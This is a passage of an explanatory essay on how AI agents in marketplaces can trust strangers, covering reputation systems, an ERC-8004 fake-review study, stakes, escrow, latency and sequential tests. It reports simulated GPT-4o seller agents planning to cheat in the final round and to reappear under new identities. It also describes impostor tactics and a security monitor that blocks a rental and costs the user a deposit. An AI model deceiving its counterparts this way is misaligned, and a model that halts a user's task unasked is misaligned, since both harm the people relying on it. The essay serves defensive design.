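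Suppose α is 0.2 and a ring of fake identities approves only of its own members. If genuine raters direct 0.01 of the total trust to the ring, its combined score settles at 0.01 × 0.8/0.2, or 0.04. Adding another thousand fakes would only split the same 0.04 among more identities. If no genuine rater approves of the ring, its score falls to zero.

This protection depends on the pre-trusted agents. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this dependence in a simulation. Attacks succeeded 4 percent of the time when EigenTrust had a pre-trusted group, compared with 14 percent when agents chose partners at random. When EigenTrust instead gave every agent the same starting trust, the rate rose to 23 percent, worse than random choice. Two strangers on the open internet may not agree on which agents to trust in advance.

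A good reputation can also mislead when an agent moves to another kind of work. In a second simulation, attackers earned high scores by writing code and praising each other, then gave bad service as security reviewers. With one EigenTrust score for all kinds of work, attacks succeeded 38 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for random choice. Separate scores for each kind of work lowered the rate to 22 percent, which was no better than choosing at random.

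### Why newcomers pay for other people's fraud

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. It sets a lower limit on every score, because a seller whose score falls below a newcomer's can do better by starting again. If newcomers start at 0.5, a seller with a score of 0.2 can get back to 0.5 by taking a new identity.

Suppose 50 honest sellers join a marketplace in a week. Over the same week, ten impostors each cheat once a day and return under a new name each time, adding 70 new names. The ten impostors then account for 58 percent of the week's new names. The buyer in the running example, who can tolerate at most one impostor among 101 sellers, would have to refuse every newcomer.

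Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, studied how easily replaced identities affect a whole community. In their model, many players with finite lives are repeatedly matched at random. Players can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. Much of the cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from players with good reputations. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, can sustain significantly more cooperation than this.

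Honest newcomers bear a cost because they look the same as cheats returning under new names. If a theft brings in $200, an established name has to be worth at least $200 more than a new one, or cheating pays. An honest newcomer also starts with the less valuable name, so it might have to fill its first 100 orders at $2 below the usual price each, although it has never cheated anyone.

### ERC-8004 in practice

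ERC-8004 is a standard for sharing reputations on Ethereum and compatible blockchains without a central operator. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and defines three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a token that points to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists its services. The owner can transfer the token to someone else.
- The Reputation Registry records feedback as a number with two tags that can name what it measures. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators.
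- The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, including attestation and proofs of inference.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every event from the first two registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. These registries held 173,473 agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback. The researchers found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry.

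| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

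Most registered identities were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 percent had no link to a registration file. The same template description was used by 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain. The study's summary says that the agents in the table's second row had a live service endpoint, but the researchers counted services declared in a valid file, so the share with a working service may be even lower. Registering a name early can be legitimate, and some platforms register identities in bulk to hand out to users.

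A buyer could learn little about real dealings from the feedback. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of it included neither a payment reference nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment the researchers looked for, even counting payments to unrelated parties.

The impostor described earlier lost $10 on 100 genuine data look-ups to earn a beta score of 0.990. At the median price on Base, 100 false reviews would cost only 27 cents.

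The registry's summary function makes this easier because it averages ratings that can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would rule out a rating that extreme, but one extra perfect rating would still be enough to raise the median agent's average to 90.

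The standard's designers anticipated part of the problem. They warn in the specification against averaging everyone's ratings, and the summary function requires the caller to choose which reviewers to count. They expected other services to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services don't exist yet.

### How certain the coordination is

To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers looked up which account first sent each reviewer the currency needed to pay transaction fees. They then traced these payments back and grouped reviewers whose funding came from the same source, including across blockchains. They excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funding sources because many unrelated people may use the same one.

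Shared funding suggests, but doesn't prove, that one party controls the accounts. A currency exchange may pay many customers from an ordinary account, and this rule could group those customers together. The method can also miss an attacker who funds each account from a different source, so the remaining feedback may still be dishonest. The study gives no error rate for the method.

In the largest groups, the reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 pieces of feedback, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73 percent of their scores were 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then made no further transactions. Because of the exclusion, the funding rule alone would have missed this group.

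The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore uncertain, especially on BNB Smart Chain, where 59.2 percent is only 45 accounts. It is much clearer that a few prolific groups produced a large part of the feedback.

The false reviews didn't always raise scores. Among agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged reviews lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, the agents that looked most usable were the most affected. Flagged reviewers had rated 81 percent of the rated agents with a valid file and a service, compared with 26 percent of all rated agents. The study did not measure whether anyone lost money as a result.

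### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

Even a perfectly accurate reputation may not keep an agent honest. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose reputation attracts business. In each period, it can serve its customers and collect a fee, or steal part of the money they have entrusted to it and start again. It cheats if

immediate gain + value of starting again − cost of resetting > value of carrying on

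Suppose a good reputation brings an agent $1,000 of orders a week. The agent can keep 6 percent of that money as its fee or steal 70 percent. It values a dollar received a week from now at 90 cents today. A new identity costs $50 to set up and attracts only $10 of orders a week. (The proportions come from the paper's numerical examples, and the dollar amounts are added here.) In the simplest version of the model, reputations change so slowly that these amounts stay constant.

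If the agent carries on, it earns $60 a week, which is worth 60/(1 − 0.9), or $600. If it cheats, it gains $700 immediately. Starting again under a new identity, which earns 60 cents a week from the following week, is worth another $5.40. After the $50 cost of resetting, cheating is worth $655.40, so the agent cheats.

| Weekly orders | Cost of a new identity | Value of carrying on | Value of cheating |
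|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 | $600 | $655 |
| $200 | $50 | $120 | $95 |
| $200 | Nothing | $120 | $203 |

The smaller agent stays honest as long as a new identity costs $50. If new identities are free, it can steal $7 a week under a series of new names, which is worth $63 today. Cheating is then profitable for an agent of any size.

In this example, a better reputation makes cheating more attractive because the agent has more of its customers' money to steal, even though it also has more future income to lose. Cheating is more profitable than staying honest once weekly orders exceed $446. Greater patience can reverse this. If the agent values a dollar received next week at 95 cents today instead of 90, staying honest with $1,000 of weekly orders is worth $1,200, while cheating is worth $661.

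A realistic agent would rebuild its reputation over time, which makes starting again more valuable and cheating more tempting. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically, cheating was generally less attractive if it forced the agent to start again under a new identity than if the agent could keep its old one with a damaged score. A marketplace therefore deters fraud better if proven theft erases the whole record instead of adding one bad rating to a long history. The model assumes that agents calculate their own advantage, and Gatta and colleagues have not yet tested it on data from real agent markets.

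### What a stake changes

A stake is money that an agent deposits in advance and forfeits if misconduct is proven. Suppose the agent with $1,000 of weekly orders must deposit $100, and locking up the money costs it 3 percent a week in lost earnings. Cheating is now worth $555, less than the $570 from carrying on honestly, so the agent stays honest. The deposit costs an honest agent $3 a week, or 5 percent of its fee.

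The stake has to be much larger when identities are free. A newcomer with $10 of weekly orders has no reputation to lose, so the stake has to remove nearly all the profit from a theft. For each dollar of orders, the newcomer can steal 70 cents or earn 6 cents honestly. If locking up money costs the same as before, the stake has to be at least 66 cents per dollar of orders. Locking up that much costs an honest newcomer a third of its fee, which makes the stake another form of dues.

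Larger stakes can also lower the quality of service. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a higher stake never makes honest agents put in more effort and may make them put in less, because each extra order earns them less. If the cost of the stake exceeds the fee, honest agents lose money.

The model assumes that every agent that cheats forfeits its stake, but in practice someone has to prove the misconduct. Zhang and colleagues added stakes to EigenTrust in their simulation of attackers who change their line of work. Forfeiture cut the success rate of attacks from 33 percent to 3 percent. Attackers still made a profit of about 9 percent when only a quarter of the bad jobs produced proof, but they lost about 52 percent when half did.

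The system's false-positive rate was 55 percent, so an honest agent would have good reason to avoid it. The researchers say a real deployment would need better thresholds, a way to appeal, and human oversight of serious penalties.

A stake must also cover all of a seller's open orders because, as with trust scores, the seller can cheat many buyers before the first complaint arrives. Gatta and colleagues therefore make the stake proportional to the business an agent handles, and Zhang and colleagues require the forfeited amount to at least equal the largest gain from one attack.

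### Whom each remedy shuts out

| Remedy | How an impostor can get past it | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings tied to proven payments | It buys from itself | Customers who pay in ways the system can't check, and users of free services |
| Verified principals | It uses a stolen or borrowed identity | People without accepted documents, or with reasons to stay anonymous |
| Stakes | It steals more than the stake or leaves no proof | Agents without spare money |
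| Entry fees | It steals more than the fee | Occasional sellers and those with low earnings |

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verifiable payment or task. Someone has to check the reference, because reviewers can write anything in that field. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6 percent of feedback that claimed a payment, the same share as for feedback with no evidence.

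Matching a review to a payment can be difficult even when the payment is real. Of 669 payment references on Base, 668 led to the same escrow account, which holds customers' money until the work is done. The payments into escrow didn't show which agent they were for, so a strict rule requiring proof of payment to the reviewed agent would have discarded honest reviews as well.

A seller can also create genuine payments by buying from itself through another account, losing only the transaction fees. If the marketplace takes a 1 percent commission, 100 false sales of $200 each cost the seller $200, as much as it can gain from one theft. The commission therefore provides more protection than the payment, but honest customers also have to pay for it.

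Verifying principals addresses both Sybil attacks and whitewashing. If a marketplace knows which person or company each agent acts for, it can count all of a principal's agents as one reviewer and extend a ban to any new agents from that principal. Xiong and colleagues similarly recommend limiting influence per principal instead of per account. But the buyer has to trust whoever checks the documents, and a determined fraudster can set up several companies.

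The buyer may not need to learn the principal's name. Zhang and colleagues propose an identifier computed from the agent's program, its settings, its user's verified identity and a random number. Outsiders can check proofs about the agent without seeing the user's details, and an investigator could later determine who was responsible. In a prototype, checking a proof took about 70 milliseconds, but producing one took at least 39 seconds, so the seller would have to prepare it before the meeting.

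An entry fee replaces the newcomer's dues with a single payment. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of slides on Friedman and Resnick's paper, includes payments for identifiers among its topics. A $200 fee removes the profit from joining, stealing $200 once and leaving. But an honest seller that makes $2 on each order needs 100 orders to earn the fee back, so someone with ten chairs to sell would not join. A refundable $200 stake would cost that person about $10 a year in lost interest at 5 percent, provided they have the $200.

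A marketplace could shut out fewer people by letting newcomers choose among these remedies. A student without savings could prove who they are, and a seller who wants to stay anonymous could deposit a stake. Impostors would also choose, so even the cheapest option has to cost them more than they can steal.

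## How speed trades against resistance to impersonation

The buying agent has two seconds to decide whether to pay a stranger $200. Making contact takes some of that time, and every safeguard takes more.

### Where two seconds go

Varshney (2026), in *The Cost of Saying Hello*, measured how long an agent needs before it can send another agent a first useful message. In that time, it fetches the other agent's description, learns what that agent can do and sets up a session if the protocol requires one. The test simulated a network with a round-trip time of 50 milliseconds, the time a message and its reply spend travelling.

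| Protocol | First contact | Repeat contact |
|---|---|---|
| MCP before July 2026 | 3 round trips, 230 ms | 3 round trips, 230 ms |
| MCP since July 2026 | 2 round trips, 122 ms | 1 round trip, 63.5 ms; or none, 6.6 ms |
| A2A | 1 round trip, 61 ms | None, 2 ms |

The number of round trips explains nearly all of the differences. Varshney tested the protocols without any authentication and left out the time to open an encrypted connection, which takes two more round trips. Suppose that the buyer does everything a careful first contact requires:

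- It opens an encrypted connection to the seller (2 round trips).
- It fetches the Agent Card (1).
- It connects to a second server and fetches the seller's public key (3).
- It exchanges certificates with the seller (1).
- It connects to a third server and asks whether the issuer has revoked the seller's certificate (3).
- It sends a signed order and receives a signed reply (1).

These 11 round trips take 550 milliseconds on Varshney's network. Between distant continents, where a round trip can take 200 milliseconds, they take 2.2 seconds, and the buyer misses its deadline unless it makes some of the requests at the same time. Distance adds far more delay here than cryptography does, since a signature check takes a fraction of a millisecond.

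A slow counterpart can also use up the time available for checks. When Varshney made the other agent wait two seconds before each response, the older version of MCP needed six seconds, and none of the clients gave up. The buyer therefore needs its own deadline and must refuse the deal if the checks aren't finished by then. If it skipped the remaining checks instead, an impostor could avoid them by answering slowly.

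Asking language models to make the decision takes much longer. For *Agentic-ZTA*, Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several agents judge each request for access to a simulated military network. Core agents check identity, certificates and threats, and any one of these agents can refuse the request. If none does, supporting agents check other factors, such as the state of the device, and the system combines all the scores into one.

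The system took 134 seconds to process a legitimate request from a drone. It refused a request with a copied certificate faster, in about 46 seconds, because it never consulted the supporting agents. Ordinary code that applied the same policies took 0.0007 seconds.

The code was also more accurate, making no mistakes on 160 invented requests, while the language models were right about 95 percent of the time. Roy and colleagues argue that agents can recognise new threats that no rule covers, but their test couldn't show this because the rules covered every case in it. The agents shared one copy of Llama 3.1 on a local machine, so a faster model on better hardware would shorten the wait considerably. It would still have to be almost 70 times as fast to meet the buyer's deadline.

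### What caching and early data give up

An agent can save time by storing information from an earlier exchange with another agent. In Varshney's test, an A2A client with a stored card was ready to send a task without contacting the other agent.

However, a stored card may be out of date. Varshney's MCP server let clients keep its description for an hour. A buyer that kept a seller's key for that long would keep accepting a stolen key for an average of 30 minutes after the seller replaced it. According to Varshney, A2A gives an agent no lightweight way to check whether its copy is current, so the agent has to fetch the card again. A buyer could reduce the risk by storing a seller's list of skills for an hour but its revocation status for only a few seconds.

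A2A also saves time by postponing the protocol version check until the first task arrives, when the receiving agent does it. Varshney's client therefore accepted a card that claimed version 99.0.0, which doesn't exist. Postponing an identity check in the same way would be dangerous, because the first task may already contain a payment or private data.

Version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, offers another shortcut called early data. A client that has connected to a server before can save one round trip by sending a request in its first message, encrypted with a key from the earlier connection. But an eavesdropper can record the message and send it again, and TLS doesn't guarantee that the server will detect the copy. Someone who later obtains the old key can also read the message.

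A repeated price request is harmless, but a repeated order could make the buyer pay twice. The buyer can avoid this by sending only requests that are safe to repeat as early data, and the nonce in its signed order gives further protection. On Varshney's network, early data would save 50 of the buyer's 2,000 milliseconds, too little to justify the risk of paying $200 twice. Neither shortcut helps with a stranger, because the buyer has nothing stored from an earlier connection.

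### How many checks it takes to trust conduct

With a signature, the buyer can tell in one exchange whether the seller has the key. Evidence about conduct builds up more slowly, because honest agents sometimes fail and impostors often succeed. For example, if honest sellers pass each of the buyer's small test tasks 99 percent of the time and impostors pass 90 percent of the time, a single pass is only weak evidence that the seller is honest.

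The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how to decide when such evidence is sufficient. In his sequential test, the buyer keeps a running ratio:

ratio = P(results so far | honest seller) / P(results so far | impostor)

The ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.10, or one tenth. The buyer accepts the seller when the ratio reaches 99, rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/99, and otherwise runs another check. With these limits, the buyer rejects roughly 1 percent of honest sellers and accepts roughly 1 percent of impostors.

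Logarithms turn the multiplications into additions, which makes it possible to estimate how long the test lasts. For an honest seller, one check raises the logarithm of the ratio on average by

0.99 × ln 1.1 + 0.01 × ln 0.1 ≈ 0.0713

The test ends at ln 99 for 99 percent of honest sellers and at −ln 99 for the rest, so the average final value is about 4.50. Dividing this by 0.0713 gives about 63 checks. An impostor fails more often, so the test needs only about 31 checks to reach a decision.

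If each check takes 61 milliseconds and the buyer runs them one after another, 63 checks take 3.8 seconds. The buyer can avoid this wait by sending all the checks at once, but then it has to choose the number in advance. To keep both error rates below 1 percent, it needs to send 113 checks and accept any seller that fails four or fewer.

The test takes much longer when impostors are more skilful. If they pass 98 percent of checks instead of 90 percent, the buyer needs about 1,440 checks to accept an honest seller, which takes almost a minute and a half.

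An impostor that passes every check defeats the test. After 49 passes in a row, the ratio reaches 107 and the buyer accepts, sooner than for the average honest seller, who occasionally fails a check. The calculation is wrong because the buyer assumed that impostors fail one check in ten. If an impostor behaves exactly like an honest seller until the final payment, every result is equally likely from both, and the correct ratio stays at 1 after any number of checks. More time doesn't help, because the two differ only at a step that hasn't happened yet.

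Agents may well plan to cheat in their last transactions. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. When asked about their plans, all the sellers said they intended to exploit the final round, after which bad ratings could no longer hurt them. About 63 percent also planned to return under a new identity. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and the questions may have suggested the idea. But people do something similar. The paper cites research on eBay that found negative feedback rose 44 percent before sellers left.

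### What mistakes cost in money

The buyer may not need error rates as low as 1 percent, since it aims to make money on average. The table shows the results for the running example, where 2 of 100 sellers are impostors, if the buyer deals only with sellers that pass all of a set number of the same checks.

| Checks | Time | Honest sellers refused | Impostors accepted | Average result per seller |
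|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 0% | 100% | $2.04 loss |
| 8 | 0.5 s | 8% | 43% | $0.09 gain |
| 16 | 1.0 s | 15% | 19% | $0.93 gain |
| 32 | 2.0 s | 28% | 3% | $1.28 gain |
| 64 | 3.9 s | 47% | 0.1% | $1.03 gain |

Most of the improvement comes in the first second. Beyond about 32 checks, the buyer loses more by refusing honest sellers than it saves by catching the remaining impostors. If impostors never failed a check, every row would show a loss.

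The buyer can also reduce the amount at risk, which requires no evidence about the seller. Suppose it runs no checks but splits the order into ten parts. It pays $20, waits for a tenth of the goods and then pays the next $20. An impostor takes the first instalment and delivers nothing, so the buyer stops. The average result is

2 × 0.98 − 20 × 0.02 = $1.56

This is slightly better than the $1.52 from the fingerprint test described earlier, which has a 7.3 percent error rate. Which method is better depends on how common impostors are.

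| Impostors among sellers | Trusting everyone | Fingerprint test | Ten instalments | Test and instalments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.02 loss | $1.69 gain | $1.78 gain | $1.82 gain |
| 2% | $2.04 loss | $1.52 gain | $1.56 gain | $1.79 gain |
| 5% | $8.10 loss | $1.03 gain | $0.90 gain | $1.69 gain |
| 10% | $18.20 loss | $0.21 gain | $0.20 loss | $1.52 gain |

Instalments do better than the test until impostors make up about 2.6 percent of sellers. Using both does best in every row, because the test reduces the number of thefts and the instalments reduce the size of each one.

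The figures for the test hold only if every impostor runs the wrong model. The figures for instalments hold only if splitting an order costs nothing, honest sellers always deliver, and each part is useful without the others. A buyer of 1,000 data look-ups can stop after 100 and keep those, but a buyer of one chair can't do much with nine tenths of it, so an impostor that withholds the last part costs the buyer the full $200. If all impostors did that, the buyer would again lose $2.04 a deal.

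The buyer must also notice a missing delivery before it pays again. With 2 percent impostors, each further instalment the buyer pays before stopping lowers the average result by 40 cents. The average is still a gain of 76 cents after three instalments, but it is a loss of 4 cents after five. An agent that pays one instalment a second therefore has to notice within four seconds to avoid an average loss.

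Stopping the agent may not be enough, because payments it has already requested can still go through. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose et al., 2026) proposes that a trusted payment service record each payment before it can take effect. To stop further payments, the service closes the record to new entries. The paper proves that the closed record includes every payment that has gone through or still could, so the service can cancel or settle those still pending.

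### The advantage of replying first

Checks also affect which seller wins the order. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which shopping agents asked restaurants and building contractors for offers. The agents, which ran on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the first offer they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases and almost never chose the third. Replying first was worth 10 to 30 times more than replying later. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer without comparing it with another.

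This rewards sellers that skip security. An honest seller may spend half a second checking the buyer's certificate, while an impostor can send an offer immediately. Suppose 2 percent of sellers are impostors, impostors always reply first, and a buyer asks three random sellers for offers and takes the first one. The chance that at least one of the three is an impostor is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent. The buyer now loses an average of $9.88 per deal instead of $2.04, even though impostors are no more common than before.

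These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between pairs of hotels. Five small models picked the first hotel listed 88 to 100 percent of the time, while the other 23, including GPT-5.4, based their choices at least partly on the hotels themselves. But Kireyev showed both hotels at once, so the experiment tested the effect of list order, not reply speed. The stronger models in Bansal's market also had little preference for the businesses at the top of the search results, but they still took the first offer that arrived.

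The buyer's software can remove the reward for speed with a few lines of ordinary code. It collects offers for one second, then shuffles them before showing them to the model. Shuffling still matters with recent models, since *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that shopping agents are strongly biased towards whatever comes first.

Agents don't necessarily choose better from a longer list. When Bansal and colleagues gave agents 100 search results instead of 3, the value customers got from their purchases fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent's time is therefore better spent checking a few sellers than finding many.

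### Stronger checks for larger sums

A perfect check, which catches every impostor and never refuses an honest seller, would earn the buyer $1.96 per seller on $200 orders, so the buyer can't afford to spend more than that on each check. With the same profit margin, the limit is about 2 cents for a $2 order and $196 for a $20,000 order. A signature check is cheap enough for all three, but half an hour of a person's attention is affordable only for the largest.

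*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that hand tasks to one another. It proposes that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks skip most checks, because the checks could cost more than the task is worth. Irreversible tasks, such as sending an email or making a trade, should face stricter checks. The paper offers a framework and doesn't test how much this saves.

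An impostor can respond by keeping each theft small. If thorough checks start at $50, the impostor can accept four orders of $49 each. To prevent this, the buyer has to apply the limit to the total it has at risk with each principal, which requires knowing who the principal is. A limit per agent is easier to apply, but an impostor can get around it by using many fake identities.

Provisional access lets an agent start work while a slower check is running. Much as with a stolen session, the possible loss is the length of the check multiplied by the number of actions per second and the value of each action. Attesting a platform, model and agent from scratch took about 26 seconds in the test described earlier. At one action per second, an impostor could take $5,200 in that time if each action were worth $200, but only $26 if the buyer limited actions to $1. Provisional access should exclude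 private data, because refusing access later can't undo the disclosure.

### Paying after delivery

Escrow lets a buyer and seller agree quickly while delaying payment to the seller. The buyer can deposit $200 with a third party within its two seconds and leave the slower check of the seller's honesty until the goods arrive. If the goods never arrive, the buyer gets its money back.

Xiong and colleagues found both arrangements in use for x402, a protocol agents use to pay over the web. Some payments reach the seller's account immediately, while others go to a shared escrow contract, which later pays the seller after deducting fees for the platform and for whoever evaluates the work. Sellers will probably pass these fees on to buyers. A fee that raised the price of the $200 order by 1 percent would cancel out the buyer's $2 gain.

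Someone also has to decide whether the seller has delivered. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that a flawless escrow can still pay for bad work if the evaluator approves it on weak evidence. They examined 12 systems and standards for trade between agents. None fully ensured that accepted work met the agreed requirements. Seven ensured it only under extra conditions, and five didn't ensure it at all. The five include x402 and Google's AP2, which authorise payments without checking the work. In two of the systems, the evaluator could also harm an honest seller by refusing to approve its work, because the seller had no guaranteed way to get the work accepted in time.

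When software can test the result, the parties may not need an evaluator. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent submits a formal proof that it has reached the agreed goal, and the escrow pays without anyone's approval. If the deadline passes first, the buyer gets a refund. This could work for booking a room at an approved hotel for at most three nights, but not for goals that code can't check, such as finding a comfortable chair.

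A deposit from the seller can cover claims about quality. In the marketplace that Lei and colleagues simulated, a seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality product and $6 by passing off a cheap one as high quality. In some runs, sellers could back a claim with $8 in escrow, and a buyer could challenge the claim for $1. A false claim then earned the seller $6 if nobody challenged it and lost it $2 if someone did. If buyers challenge a share c of the false claims, cheating earns on average

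6 − 8c

which is less than the honest $4 once c exceeds a quarter. Unlike a bad rating, losing the deposit hurts just as much in the final round.

The deposits reduced counterfeit sales from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0. It is uncertain how much they help in general, because the results depended heavily on the setting. When sellers could talk to one another and faced financial pressure, there were only 7 to 10 counterfeit sales per run even without deposits. During a simulated price war, deposits made almost no difference, with 8.0 counterfeit sales with deposits and 9.8 without. The simulation also revealed every product's true quality after the sale, so buyers did not have to argue over it as they would in a real dispute.

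Escrow can't protect money that an agent needs to do its job. If a principal gives a trading agent $10,000 to invest, the agent has to control the money before anyone can judge the result. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes insurance for such tasks. An underwriter estimates the risk, charges a premium, may require a deposit from the agent, and pays the customer if the agent fails in a way the contract lists.

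Insurance makes losses predictable but doesn't make an unprofitable deal profitable. If 2 percent of sellers are impostors, covering a $200 payment to a random seller costs the underwriter $4 on average, twice what the buyer earns from an honest deal. The buyer gains from insurance only if the underwriter can tell sellers apart better than the buyer can and charges less for the safer ones.

### Deliberate delay

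Waiting before a payment becomes final gives other people time to notice a fraud. If buyers take three days to complain, as in an earlier example, a marketplace could hold every payment for four days so that complaints arrive before the seller is paid. At 5 percent annual interest, the wait would cost an honest seller about 11 cents on a $200 order.

A delay can also give a person time to review an agent's request. In *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that trade on people's behalf, a payment that breaks the principal's rules goes into a queue. The principal can approve, reject or change it, and by default the request expires after 30 minutes. Payments within the rules go through at full speed. The principal has to set the rules carefully, because people who get too many requests may start approving them by reflex.

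Waiting an hour before paying a stranger helps a buyer only if new information could emerge in that time. For example, a victim might complain, an issuer might revoke a certificate or a person might review the payment. Some deals also can't wait, such as one at a price that is valid for only a few seconds.

### When refusing is expensive

In the calculations so far, a buyer that refuses an honest seller loses only the $2 it would have earned. It can lose much more if the refusal comes in the middle of a longer task.

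Bhatia and Neuman illustrate this with the invented flat rental mentioned earlier. The personal assistant agent has already paid a holding deposit, which the user forfeits if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification, because of either an outdated permission or a planted instruction. A security monitor flags the demand as excessive and stops the whole transaction. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit, has no flat and sees only a generic error message.

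Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that a person handling the application could also lose the deposit. But that person could first object, ask for a manager or decide that the flat is worth handing over a bank statement, whereas the monitor makes the choice without asking.

Even a modest cost of refusing honest sellers changes which checks are worthwhile. If each honest seller that fails the fingerprint test costs the buyer $21 beyond the missed gain, the average profit of $1.52 disappears. Above about $50, the buyer would lose less money by trusting everyone than by using the test.

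Bhatia and Neuman suggest that how confident an agent must be before it acts should depend mainly on whether anyone can undo the action. They also want each permission to include instructions for undoing what it allows. For example, a permission to reserve money would include the authority to release it, so that an agent at another company could clean up after a failure without knowing the user's original plan. No instruction can recover a forfeited deposit, so there the system should explain the choice to the user before it stops. Bhatia and Neuman don't claim to have solved the problem that the user may be asleep.

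Bhatia and Neuman also warn that easy recovery could make developers careless. If software quietly reverses every mistake, developers may let agents guess more often to avoid interrupting people. Nobody has measured whether this happens with agents. Bhatia and Neuman propose that every reversal count against the reputation of the agent that caused it, even if the user lost nothing.

The slowest and strictest checks belong before the first irreversible payment, when it is easiest to refuse. The assistant could have asked the agency's agent which documents it required before paying the deposit, and walked away without losing money if the list was unreasonable. This wouldn't have helped if someone had hijacked the agency's agent after the payment. The user would then have had to choose between losing the deposit and handing over the data.
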